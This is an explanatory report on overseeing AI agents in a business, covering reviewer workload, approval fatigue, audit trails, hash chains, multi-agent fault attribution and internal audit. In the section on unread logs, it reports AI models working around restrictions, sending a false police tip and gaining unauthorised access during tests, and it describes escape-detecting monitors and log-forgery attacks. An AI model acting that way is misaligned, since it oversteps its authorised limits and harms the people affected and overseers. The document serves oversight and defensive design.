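If a company's systems make 10,000 decisions a day and refer 3% of them to people, there are 300 to review. At four minutes each, that takes 20 hours a day. Four people could do it if each can concentrate on reviews for five hours a shift and the work arrives evenly. But the work seldom arrives evenly. If a storm causes 100 of the referrals in a single hour, they take nearly seven hours to review, and the company needs seven reviewers at once.

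The reviews cost $1,500 a day at $5 each. If 0.5% of the referred decisions are wrong, the reviewers together see an average of 1.5 errors a day and catch 0.9. Each reviewer handles 75 cases a day and sees an error about once every three days, which gives them little practice at spotting errors. A better filter would send them fewer correct decisions.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how good that filter will be. *READY or Not* (2026) tests a policy that sends a case to a person when a signal such as the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recounts that two of the systems in that paper differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. With 10,000 decisions a day and four minutes a review, the difference would be 64 hours of work daily. Both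 shares are around ten times the 3% assumed here, so a firm should measure its own share before hiring reviewers.

*READY or Not* also tested sending people every case in which the AI answered that the data was missing or ambiguous, however confident it seemed. This was expected to waste reviewers' time, but on average it required no more review. The cases were not about freight, but the result supports requiring the distributor's system to ask a person when the forecast is missing.

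When reviews pile up, managers will be tempted to let reviewers approve faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. If the queue exceeds that limit, the firm must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without such a rule, reviewers would be most rushed during a disruption such as a storm, when the agent is probably making more mistakes.

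### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The 60% in the referral rule was only an assumption. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that used a web browser. The participants could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser, and the agent needed their approval before any irreversible action. Participant and agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They also failed in 5 of 10 attempts to collect a set of recipes and in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart. In the failed pizza attempt, the agent's log recorded that three items had been added, and the participant believed it although the browser showed two.

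The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. There were too few participants for the failure rates to reliably predict how often a trained dispatcher would miss errors. But the increased confidence among people who missed errors is a good reason not to judge an approval screen by whether staff like it.

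Time pressure changes how people use advice, though not always for the worse. In *If AI agents are autonomous, do they still need human managers?*, an article on the software company ServiceNow's website, Struble and McKinlay (2026) report that reliance on an algorithm rose from 39% to 48% under high pressure in experiments described in *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026). They attribute the increase to speed rather than trust.

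According to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, roughly 400 people recommended jokes to simulated customers waiting in a queue. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others. In some versions, they could also see an algorithm's suggestion. Snyder and colleagues told the high-pressure group that a new customer would arrive every eight seconds on average, and that they would earn more for well-liked jokes and for quick service. They played five rounds of five minutes.

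People took the algorithm's advice more often when the queue was busy, and also when the algorithm was better. Participants with the better algorithm recommended better jokes than those with none, while those with the worse one did slightly worse, so relying on the algorithm more did not in itself mean making more mistakes. But people with a good algorithm and a long queue increasingly defaulted to its advice in later rounds, which should worry the distributor. Defaulting is sensible when recommending jokes, where a mistake costs a few cents, but a dispatcher could easily form the same habit with an agent that is right 199 times out of 200.

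Replacing the dispatcher with a second AI system would not remove the problem. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked nine figures in short business briefs that another AI had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

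The evidence is more encouraging for people who know something that the algorithm does not. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment at a US car-parts chain, where letting staff adjust the forecasts that fed its inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. In another study it describes, people predicting demand tended to give an algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they had useful information of their own, but telling them which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from it. A line on the dispatcher's screen reading "This route does not take temperature into account" might therefore be more useful than a page of the agent's reasoning.

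The screen should also make checking easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that verifying an output must take less effort than accepting it uncritically, because reviewers who skim are weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. For the salmon, the screen should show the cargo, its value and the temperature along the road next to the approve button. The same work cautions that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work through long tasks.

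### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that approving an agent's actions makes people worse at judging them. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests, which the researchers call "approval fatigue". People who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill to evaluate it. For example, a dispatcher who has only approved an agent's actions for two years may no longer remember how hot the southern road gets. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better a machine is, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

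Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, tired reviewers will reward plans that are confident and easy to skim. Later models may then produce more such plans, which are harder to check properly.

This position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. Studies of automation have long described the loss of skill, but the training loop is only a possibility, which the researchers have not measured. Some of their evidence is early, such as programmers' own reports of losing concentration and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

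Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan that the person must keep in mind. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these tools help, but point out that no display can make up for an exhausting shift or an unqualified reviewer. A third is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

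Despite its title, the paper favours keeping people involved but asking for their approval less often. Firms would set limits within which routine actions need no approval, and reviewers would handle only decisions that require judgement. Reviewers would take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly work without AI, and they would not gain personally from what they approve. In some cases they would record their own choice before seeing the agent's. At the distributor, a dispatcher could plan a few routes by hand every night and, for the most valuable loads, choose a road before seeing the agent's choice. This would be slower, but a dispatcher who first looked at the cargo of fish and the weather map would be more likely to consider the heat.

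### Oversight as quality control

Salgado-Criado, who studies operations management in Madrid, would treat the dispatcher's approval of each reroute as part of the process that chooses routes, not as oversight of it. In a factory, staff and machines make the product, and a quality assurance committee monitors the output and corrects the process. By analogy, oversight of routing belongs to someone outside the process who can see how the whole arrangement performs and has the power to change it. Salgado-Criado considers it a basic design flaw to place a person in the process merely so that someone can take responsibility.

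The distinction is useful because the people doing each job find different problems. The dispatcher might have stopped the salmon shipment, but only someone who looked at months of results could have discovered that the reroutes were losing money on average.

Quality control also supplies the numbers needed for the referral rule. Of the 10,000 daily decisions, 9,700 go ahead without review. If an inspector checks a random 100 of these each day, that makes 3,000 a month. An error rate of 0.5% would produce about 15 errors, so finding 30 would be strong evidence that the agent had got worse. But sampling is poor at catching rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions would appear in the sample about once every 100 days, so the distributor would still need its cap on cargo value.

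The firm can estimate d by planting errors among the referrals and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, as does *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the reviewers catch 12 of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That would put the basic threshold between about $1,230 and $2,780. The planted errors must never reach a driver. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to rate employees.

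Wrongly rejecting a decision rarely costs the same as wrongly accepting one. The distributor loses $6,000 when it wrongly rejects a reroute, but wrongly accepting the salmon reroute lost it a net $394,000. It could reject 65 good reroutes to stop one like that and still save money. A manager who judged dispatchers by how seldom they intervened would encourage them to accept bad reroutes, which is the more expensive mistake.

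Salgado-Criado interviewed ten executives at airlines, hotels, banks and retailers in 2023, before most companies used agents. In every case the executives described, a person was ultimately responsible for overseeing the AI. Overseers sometimes had to change its goal. A data science director at a retail chain said staff had to change the pricing model itself because it optimized for the highest margins even when shops needed to clear excess stock.

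### A target met and a supplier ruined

An agent with a badly chosen goal can do great damage even when it stays within its limits. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, imagines a company using an agent to cut its purchasing costs. The agent does exactly what the company asked. It renegotiates contracts on a large scale, gets slightly better terms in each, and drives a critical supplier out of business.

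A cap might not help. In a hypothetical case, the company buys $10 million of parts a year from a supplier that keeps 4% of its sales as profit and has few other customers. The agent may not cut any price by more than 1% in one negotiation. It negotiates ten times and gets 0.5% off each time. Each cut is well within the limit, but together they lower the price by 4.9% and leave the supplier selling at a loss. An approval step would probably not help either, because each request would look like a small saving.

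The company could cap the total price cut for each supplier. But the agent's goal would still reward other ways of saving money, such as paying later, which can also make a supplier run out of cash and fail. Adding more caps has the same limitation, because each one blocks only one way of causing the harm.

It would be better to include the harm in the goal, as the distributor should have done with spoilage. The agent would then minimise

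price + (chance that the supplier fails × cost of losing it).

The price cuts save about $489,000 a year. If losing the supplier would cost $5 million, the cuts cost more than they save, on average, once they raise the supplier's yearly chance of failure by more than about ten percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, so the company should also keep its caps.

Sharma advises boards to "audit the reward, not the route", meaning that they should examine an agent's goal instead of its thousands of separate decisions. Boards should examine the goal, but somebody still has to look at individual decisions, because that is often how people find out that the goal is wrong. A buyer who phoned the supplier after the third price cut might have learned that the supplier was already laying off staff.

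## Audit trails

Examining a single decision, such as a supplier's third price cut or the salmon's new route, requires a record of it. An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record from which people can reconstruct a decision and its authorisation. Ordinary software logs rarely contain enough information for this because engineers design them for finding faults. A log could record that the dispatch system sent a new route at 2:06, but not which cost formula produced it or who had allowed the agent to move a $400,000 load.

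### The record of one reroute

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which an agent acted, including the people and systems involved, the data, the model versions and the approvals. Under the framework in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), the system stores the agent's objectives, constraints and permissions before the agent starts, then its actions, tool use, and any human approval or override while it works.

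The distributor could have kept the following record of the reroute. In this version, the weather service replied in a format the agent could not read.

| Entry | What it contains for the salmon | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Closure reported 2:02, weather requested 2:04, route sent 2:06 | In what order did things happen? |
| System version | Routing agent 3.1, the vendor's model of 9 June, cost formula 12 | What would an investigator have to rerun? |
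| Inputs as received | Position, deadline, penalty, fuel prices, tolls, closure, and a weather reply with no readable temperature | Did the agent have the forecast? |
| Goal in force | Lowest total of fuel, tolls and expected lateness penalty | Did the goal include spoilage? |
| Limits in force | May reroute any load, with no cap on cargo value | Did the agent exceed its authority? |
| Options considered | Wait, $9,100; northern detour, $9,900; southern road, $3,100 | What did the agent reject, and at what estimated cost? |
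| Action | Southern route sent to truck 118 | What did the agent change? |
| Agent's identity | The routing agent's own account | Which system acted? |
| Delegation | Head of logistics, 4 March, all loads, no end date | Who allowed it? |
| Human approval | None required, none given | Could anyone have stopped it beforehand? |
| Outcome | Trailer above 4°C from 11:40, load refused at 16:20, $400,000 lost | What did the decision lead to? |

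The third entry would have shown whether the agent had the forecast. It has to record what the agent received, because the weather service's own archive would show a forecast of 38°C whether or not the agent received it.

The approval entry should read "none required", since a blank could also mean that an approval was lost. The outcome arrives hours later from other systems, so it needs the same reference number as the decision. An analyst could then use that number to compare predicted savings with actual losses every month.

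Software outside the agent should write these entries and record requests for approval, because an agent's own report of what it did cannot serve as the sole record. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their framework with an agent that drafts emails to customers. In its log, a language model decides whether the condition for asking a person has been met. If that model wrongly decides that nobody needs to be asked, the log should contain its decision and the facts it had, or an investigator will see only that no request went out. Cheng and colleagues did not test the framework in a working business.

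The vendor may hold some of the entries, such as the model version and the exact text the model received, and may delete them long before a dispute starts. The distributor therefore needs a contract that gives it copies as the decisions happen.

### Identity and delegation

If an agent works through an employee's login, its actions are logged under the employee's name, and nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. Each agent therefore needs its own account. If the distributor runs 40 copies of the routing agent, the log also has to identify which copy acted, since only one may have lost its weather feed.

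Knowing which agent acted does not show whether it had permission. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes research on authenticated delegation, which treats authority as having a defined scope and being open to checking and withdrawal. A general request does not authorise everything an agent might do to fulfil it. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "update the project". That instruction does not by itself permit the agent to edit a colleague's record, even if the user's login makes this technically possible.

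A useful delegation entry therefore states who gave the permission, to which agent, for which actions, until when, and whether the agent may pass it on. Suppose the routing agent asks a booking agent to hire a replacement trailer for $3,000. The booking agent's record should link to the routing agent's request and, through it, to the head of logistics. If the head of logistics never allowed the routing agent to spend money, the booking system should refuse the request. A firm's register of agents can list standing permissions, but the trail is needed to show which of them applied at 2:06.

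### Making changes detectable

After a $400,000 loss, several people with access to the log may wish that it said something else. A hash chain makes later changes easier to detect. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, and a tiny change in the text produces a completely different string. For each new entry, the system stores

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i),

where e_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the value stored with the previous entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two texts end to end. Each value thus depends on every entry before it.

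A toy hash, simple enough to calculate by hand, shows how the chain works. It starts at 0. Each entry's hash is the previous value multiplied by 7, plus the entry, keeping only the last two digits. Suppose the forecast did reach the agent, and someone later changes it from 38°C to 28°C.

| Entry | Original | Stored value | After the change | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in °C | 38 | 38 | 28 | 28 |
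| Route number | 41 | 07 | 41 | 37 |
| Hour of arrival | 15 | 64 | 15 | 74 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 74 where the log has 64, and knows that somebody has altered the log. But the toy function is easy to cheat. If the forger also changed the route number from 41 to 11, the second value would return to 07 and the last to 64. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

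A hash chain preserves entries even if they were false when written. In MANGO Arena, the software logged failed calls to a model as orders for zero units, and hashing that log would have preserved the error. A hash also doesn't prove who wrote an entry, so each agent needs to sign its entries with a secret digital key.

If someone deletes an entry from the middle, the values after it no longer match. But an event that nobody logged leaves no gap, and a forger can remove the latest entries undetected because the shortened chain is still valid. The distributor can catch some omissions by comparing the trail with independent counts. If drivers' devices received 212 new routes and the trail contains 211, one entry is missing.

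Someone who controls the whole log can also change an entry and then recalculate every later value. To detect this, the distributor can regularly send the latest value to an outsider, such as its insurer, who learns nothing about the shipments from it. A rewritten chain will not match the value the outsider holds. This protects only entries made before the last value was sent. If the distributor sends the value each midnight, someone could rewrite the 2:06 reroute undetected for almost 22 hours. Sending it hourly would cut that to 54 minutes.

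Hash chains are an old technique, and proposals for governing AI agents now often include them. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose, but have not built, software that would check each AI action against company policy and automatically add the result to a hash-chained log, so that nobody has to assemble evidence before an audit.

### Finding a cause across several agents

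An intact record can still be hard to interpret when several agents contributed to a loss. Suppose a second agent, which saves fuel by raising the temperature setting in refrigerated trailers, raised it for the salmon that night. If the hot road and the higher setting would each have ruined the fish alone, each agent's vendor can truthfully say that the fish would have spoiled anyway.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a method for such cases. Every agent signs its messages, and each message contains an instruction or report, references to the earlier messages that prompted it, and the effect that its sender intends. A recorder seals the messages in batches and gives the resulting hash to every interested party, such as the vendor, the operator and the insurer. The firm must also register each agent's duties and define the harm in measurable terms, for example a trailer above 4°C.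 When the harm occurs, the software, also called Audita, works through these steps:

1. It checks the signatures, references and seals, and sorts the messages into verified, suspect and missing.
2. It follows the references backwards from the harm and collects the verified messages that led to it.
3. It discards commands that never took effect. If the trailer was offline and its setting never changed, the fuel agent drops out here.
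4. It looks for the smallest sets of commands or omissions that, if different, would have prevented the harm, and grades them.
5. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.
6. It checks whether the agents involved broke their registered duties.

The grade in the fourth step is

responsibility = 1 ÷ (causes that must change together + other events held fixed).

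Events held fixed are those the analysis must keep as they actually happened for the change to make a difference. With the hot road and the higher setting, the fish is saved only if both commands change, and no other event has to be held fixed, so each agent gets ½.

In a simpler case, the fuel agent does nothing, but a third agent, the checking agent, fails in its duty to hold any chilled load whose forecast is missing. Either changing the route or holding the load would have saved the fish, so the routing agent and the checking agent each get a grade of 1. The grades are therefore not shares of the $400,000, as Du and Chen point out, and a court would still have to divide the bill.

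Only the checking agent broke a duty in this case. The routing agent minimised the cost formula, which was all the distributor had required of it, so Audita would report it as involved but not at fault. If the distributor had also registered a duty to refuse routes without a forecast, both agents would be at fault on the same facts. When Du and Chen changed the registered duties but not the causes, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. A firm that lets its vendor write the list of duties therefore gives the vendor much of the control over which agents are found at fault.

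### How well Audita worked

In the first set of tests, AI agents solved school mathematics problems. One agent planned, three solved the problem separately, another combined their answers, and the last checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, with 0 meaning a perfect match. A language model that had to name the agent at fault scored 0.589. Shapley-value attribution, which averages an agent's effect over different combinations of agents, scored 0.223. The version of Audita that never saw the problems' correct answers scored 0.159.

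The language model scored low because no single agent's name could fully account for most of the failures. In 138 of the 145, a solver's mistake and the combining agent's failure to correct it both contributed.

The second set of tests used a simulated facility full of robots, with incidents modelled on 42 public reports of robot accidents. Audita recovered the correct grades exactly. It also named nobody in 300 accidents that had no culprit, while language models named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. A manager who gives a chatbot an incident log and asks who was at fault will therefore probably get a name, even if nobody was. But the researchers' main model was Qwen2.5-72B, and newer models may do better.

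Du and Chen graded every method by the definition of responsibility that Audita was designed to use, which gives Audita an advantage. Without its list of duties, Audita's error on the mathematics problems rose to 0.408, the same as that of an existing method that changes one step at a time. The tests with forged records depend less on that definition. Forged messages had no effect when Audita could check signatures, but without signatures they led it to blame an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. Deleted messages made its results less certain, but it flagged every deletion and never cleared the culprit.

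An insider with a valid key can do more. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker made an innocent agent a real cause of the harm. For instance, a malicious agent might wait for an ordinary message from the weather agent and use it as the trigger for a bad route. The weather agent is then a cause, because the loss would not have happened without its message. Audita recorded the innocent agent's involvement each time but never found it at fault, because it had broken no duty.

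These results assume that the firm can rerun the system exactly, that all communication between agents passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. The distributor would struggle to rerun its system exactly, because it rents its agent's language model and the same inputs may produce a different route. Audita can then only estimate how much the risk changes over many reruns. When Du and Chen applied a reduced version to 184 stored logs of runs that nobody could repeat, it identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models.

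The second assumption fails if agents coordinate by other means, such as a shared spreadsheet. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but assigned none of it wrongly. Each additional candidate cause also doubles the calculation time. With about eight causes the calculation takes a second, so 20 would take a little over an hour and 30 about seven weeks.

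Du and Chen have not tried the method on physical robots or in a working company. The method also needs an event that happens at a definite time, so it could help explain one spoiled load but cannot analyse a gradual harm, such as months of reroutes that each looked profitable but together lost money.

### How records change the work

Keeping records on people changes how they behave. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use the title term for the process in which an organisation rearranges its work to produce records for others to inspect, with unintended side effects. They build on Philip Agre's work from the 1990s on how companies reorganise jobs so that computers can track them. One of their examples is "coffee badging", in which employees tap their cards at the office door to satisfy an attendance system and then leave. Amazon responded by counting only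 visits of at least two hours, which meant also tracking when people left.

The researchers surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Most respondents' organisations (87%) already kept some records automatically. Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the change positive. For example, some employees had become more careful with customers' details.

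But 47% said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 respondents reported that employees had pushed back or tried to evade the system. One described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. Another mentioned the "Orwellian feeling" of being recorded. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience, so the survey is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they do. The questions were also not specifically about AI agents.

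The distributor could create the same problem if managers used the trail to rank dispatchers, who would then hesitate to overrule the agent. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict how such records can be used to monitor workers. A stronger safeguard would be to keep the dispatchers' names out of managers' routine reports and release them only for an investigation.

Business secrets need protecting too. The record of one reroute contains the buyer's penalty terms, the driver's location and the distributor's cost formula. Some of the survey's respondents feared that competitors would obtain their records or that cloud providers would use them. Jenkins and colleagues recommend layered audit trails, which show each reader only what they are entitled to know. The salmon's buyer might see the times, the route, the temperatures and the name of the person accountable for the agent,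 while an internal auditor sees everything. Shi and DiFranzo add that every version should carry the original record's identifier, so that the buyer's version cannot diverge from what happened.

Privacy law can require the distributor to delete a driver's details after a time, but deleting them from a chained entry would break the chain. The distributor can instead keep the details in a separate file and put only a hash computed from that file and a secret random number into the chain. It can then delete the file and the number without breaking the chain.

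Storage is a smaller problem for most operational decisions, although Chappidi and colleagues cite work in which mobile apps generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. If the distributor's systems make 10,000 decisions a day and each record takes two megabytes, the trail grows by 20 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year, which a company can afford to store. It could keep full records of expensive loads until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and shorten the other records after a few months, or after the legal minimum where one applies. Keeping the ability to rerun a decision is harder, because the vendor may withdraw the model.

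### Traces without remedies

A good record helps the salmon's buyer only if the buyer can use it to challenge the decision. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 published items about AI agents for information on both records and challenges, and noted which functions each item clearly described. Of these items, 46 were research papers and the rest were mainly technical documents and governance frameworks.

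| Function | Items that clearly described it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 |
| A check placed before an important action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Many more items mentioned human review, rollback or feedback without explaining how it worked. For example, 38 of them partly described recovery. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because it does not undo the effects of the first attempt, such as a sent email. Only one item gave a clear way to challenge decisions, and it discussed contestable AI in general rather than a working agent.

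These counts do not measure how many companies lack such safeguards. The researchers chose items with plenty of technical detail, one person did the coding, and a company may have an unpublished appeals process. There is also little reason to discuss complaints in a research paper about how well an agent books flights. But the same pattern appeared in the 17 documents that were not research papers. Nine of them clearly described traces, and none clearly described recovery.

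Shi and DiFranzo argue that detailed traces can become a substitute for accountability, because they leave the people affected to find and prove an error when it is too late to prevent it. The salmon's buyer is in an even worse position, because the buyer never used the agent, cannot see its log, and may not know that software chose the road. The distributor would have to tell the buyer that an agent changed the route, supply the reference number, and name someone with the power to correct the account or pay compensation.

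### Logs that nobody reads

Reading the distributor's 10,000 daily records at four minutes each would take 667 hours a day. Most records will therefore go unread unless something draws attention to them. Even a company whose business is studying AI failures can take months to notice one.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One of the actions was on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the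 police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable" and put it at two months, though it was 81 days.

Anthropic had been searching its records during that time, but for break-ins. On 30 July it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 items and blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. A search for unauthorised access may easily miss a polite message in a public web form.

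The same difficulty affects automatic monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much better than finding the problem in a log weeks later. Yet it might not have stopped the false tip, because that model's task was to work on web pages, so its access to them was expected.

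A simple rule could have alerted the distributor's night supervisor whenever a chilled load changed route without a readable temperature. The rule needs only three entries from the record, and it would have sent the alert at 2:06, while the truck could still turn back. People still have to read a random sample of records to look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Where the 38% comes from

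Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi write that only 38% of organisations monitor their AI traffic end to end, meaning prompts, tool calls and outputs, and only 17% monitor exchanges between agents. They attribute these figures to a March 2026 survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group that promotes security standards for AI agents, and cite the news site Help Net Security. The site's article on the consortium's briefing, *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, contains neither figure.

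Both come from an earlier survey by Akto, a San Francisco company. Akash Vineet, its chief of staff, gives them in almost the same words in *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025*. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported the 38% in its December account of Akto's findings, three months before the supposed source appeared. The two surveys may have been mixed up because Digital Commerce 360 and Help Net Security both report that only 21% of respondents had complete visibility of what their agents could do.

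The figures are weaker evidence when traced to the correct source. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* draws on just over 100 security leaders and AI specialists, not the "hundreds" that Digital Commerce 360 reported. Even with a random sample of 100, the true value behind the 38% could be anywhere from about 28% to 48%, and Akto does not claim that its sample was random. Akto also sells software that monitors AI agents. The 17% is particularly hard to interpret because nearly a third of the organisations were still experimenting with agents, and some of them may have had no agents that communicated with each other.

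A larger survey had more favourable results. Dynatrace, which also sells monitoring software, surveyed 919 senior leaders involved in AI agents at companies with at least $100 million in revenue, according to APMdigest's *Enterprises Are Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point*. Once their agents were in operation, 57% of respondents used observability tools, which show engineers what a running system is doing. This does not contradict Akto's 38%, because a company can use such tools and still be unable to follow a decision from the first instruction to the final result.

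## Internal audit, agent registers and management standards

Named owners, authority limits and audit trails can all stop working without anyone noticing. The distributor's engineers might set up good logging for the routing agent in January, and a software update in March might stop the weather entries from reaching the log. The head of logistics relies on the agent for savings and has little reason to look for faults in it. Many companies therefore use the three lines model, which separates the people who run the business, those who advise them on its risks, and those who check the work.

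### Three lines at the distributor

Operating managers, the first line, run the trucks and manage the dangers this creates. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, supply expertise, write rules and challenge the operating managers. Internal audit, the third line, checks both groups and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks.

| Group | At the distributor | What it could have found before the salmon spoiled |
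|---|---|---|
| Operating managers | Head of logistics, night supervisor, engineers | The cost formula leaves out heat |
| Risk and compliance staff | Food safety manager, lawyers | The agent may move chilled food, but no rule limits the temperature on its route |
| Internal audit | An auditor who reports to the board's audit committee | Nobody has compared the agent's predicted savings with its actual losses |

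If the food safety manager caps the cargo the agent can move alone at $100,000, an auditor rather than the manager should test whether the dispatch system blocks a $150,000 load, because the manager would be checking their own rule. For the same reason, the auditor should not choose the cap.

The origins of the three lines of defense model are obscure, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), but regulators began to recommend it after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed the model. The survey left out people who had never heard of it, so the true share was probably lower.

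Operating managers, risk staff and auditors catch more dangers between them when they don't all rely on the same evidence. Suppose the managers miss 40% of dangers, the risk staff miss half of those that remain, and the auditors miss 70% of the rest. Then all three miss 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14%. If all three rely on a monthly report that the logistics department writes, and one danger in ten never appears in it, the share rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 23%. Schuett cites critics who describe this weakness, saying that risk staff may not realise they see only what the operating managers choose to show them. An auditor who reads the agent's records and phones a few customers is therefore more useful than one who reads the report.

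### Schuett's version for AI companies

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, addressed his work to companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In 2022 none of them appeared to use the three lines model, although the large technology companies had internal auditors.

Schuett proposes that each research lead or product manager handle the risks of their own project. Managers of wider areas rank above them, and preferably a single executive, such as the chief technology officer, holds the top role, because sharing it between executives would dilute responsibility. The existing risk and legal teams advise and challenge these people, and a chief risk officer is accountable for the process. Schuett would rather widen these teams' duties than create a separate AI risk team, also to avoid diluting responsibility.

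Schuett also advises against giving this role to a company's technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see risk management as their responsibility. That advice is questionable, because risk staff often lack the skill to challenge the people they oversee, according to one criticism Schuett reports, and a company's safety researchers may be the only employees outside the product teams who understand its models. The researchers could challenge the product teams on technical matters while the risk team keeps the formal duty.

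Internal audit checks everyone else's work. It can examine the model, its effects or the company's compliance, and it can hire a red team, which deliberately looks for ways to make a system fail. Large companies would add AI specialists to their audit units. Research laboratories would first have to create an audit unit or give at least one person the job.

Schuett expects three benefits from internal audit. Auditors may notice a danger that two teams each thought the other was handling. They may find safeguards that seem sound as written but fail in practice. They also give the board information that hasn't passed through the executives, on whom part-time directors otherwise depend. External auditors could provide such information too, but they may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and they see the company only at the time of their visit. Schuett would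 use them in addition to internal audit.

Most of these practices apply to the distributor, since they came from ordinary businesses. The main difference is that the distributor rents its language model and cannot inspect how the vendor trained it. Its auditor can still test the agent by giving it a made-up load of fish and checking which road it picks.

### An audit before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), published two years before Schuett's work, sets out how to audit one AI system from start to finish. Most of the team worked at Google. They borrowed methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and later AI audits have drawn heavily on theirs. The audit takes place during development, when the company can still change or abandon the system, and checks the system against principles the company has already declared, such as safety or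 fairness.

The procedure has five stages. The team illustrates it with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

1. **Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements and states its principles. The auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could hurt, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. A faulty photo booth seems likely only to annoy people, while a faulty screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.
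2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who built which part, draw how the parts connect, and interview the people involved. They also start listing possible failures. The photo booth turns out to be less harmless than it looked, because it may never take a picture of someone who is autistic or whose culture frowns on smiling for photographs.
3. **Collecting documents.** The auditors gather descriptions of the model and its data, and use a checklist to find what is missing. They may require the product team to write a missing document, or write it themselves. The data sheet for the smile detector shows that 77.8% of the people in its training pictures were 45 or younger, so it may work less well for older customers.
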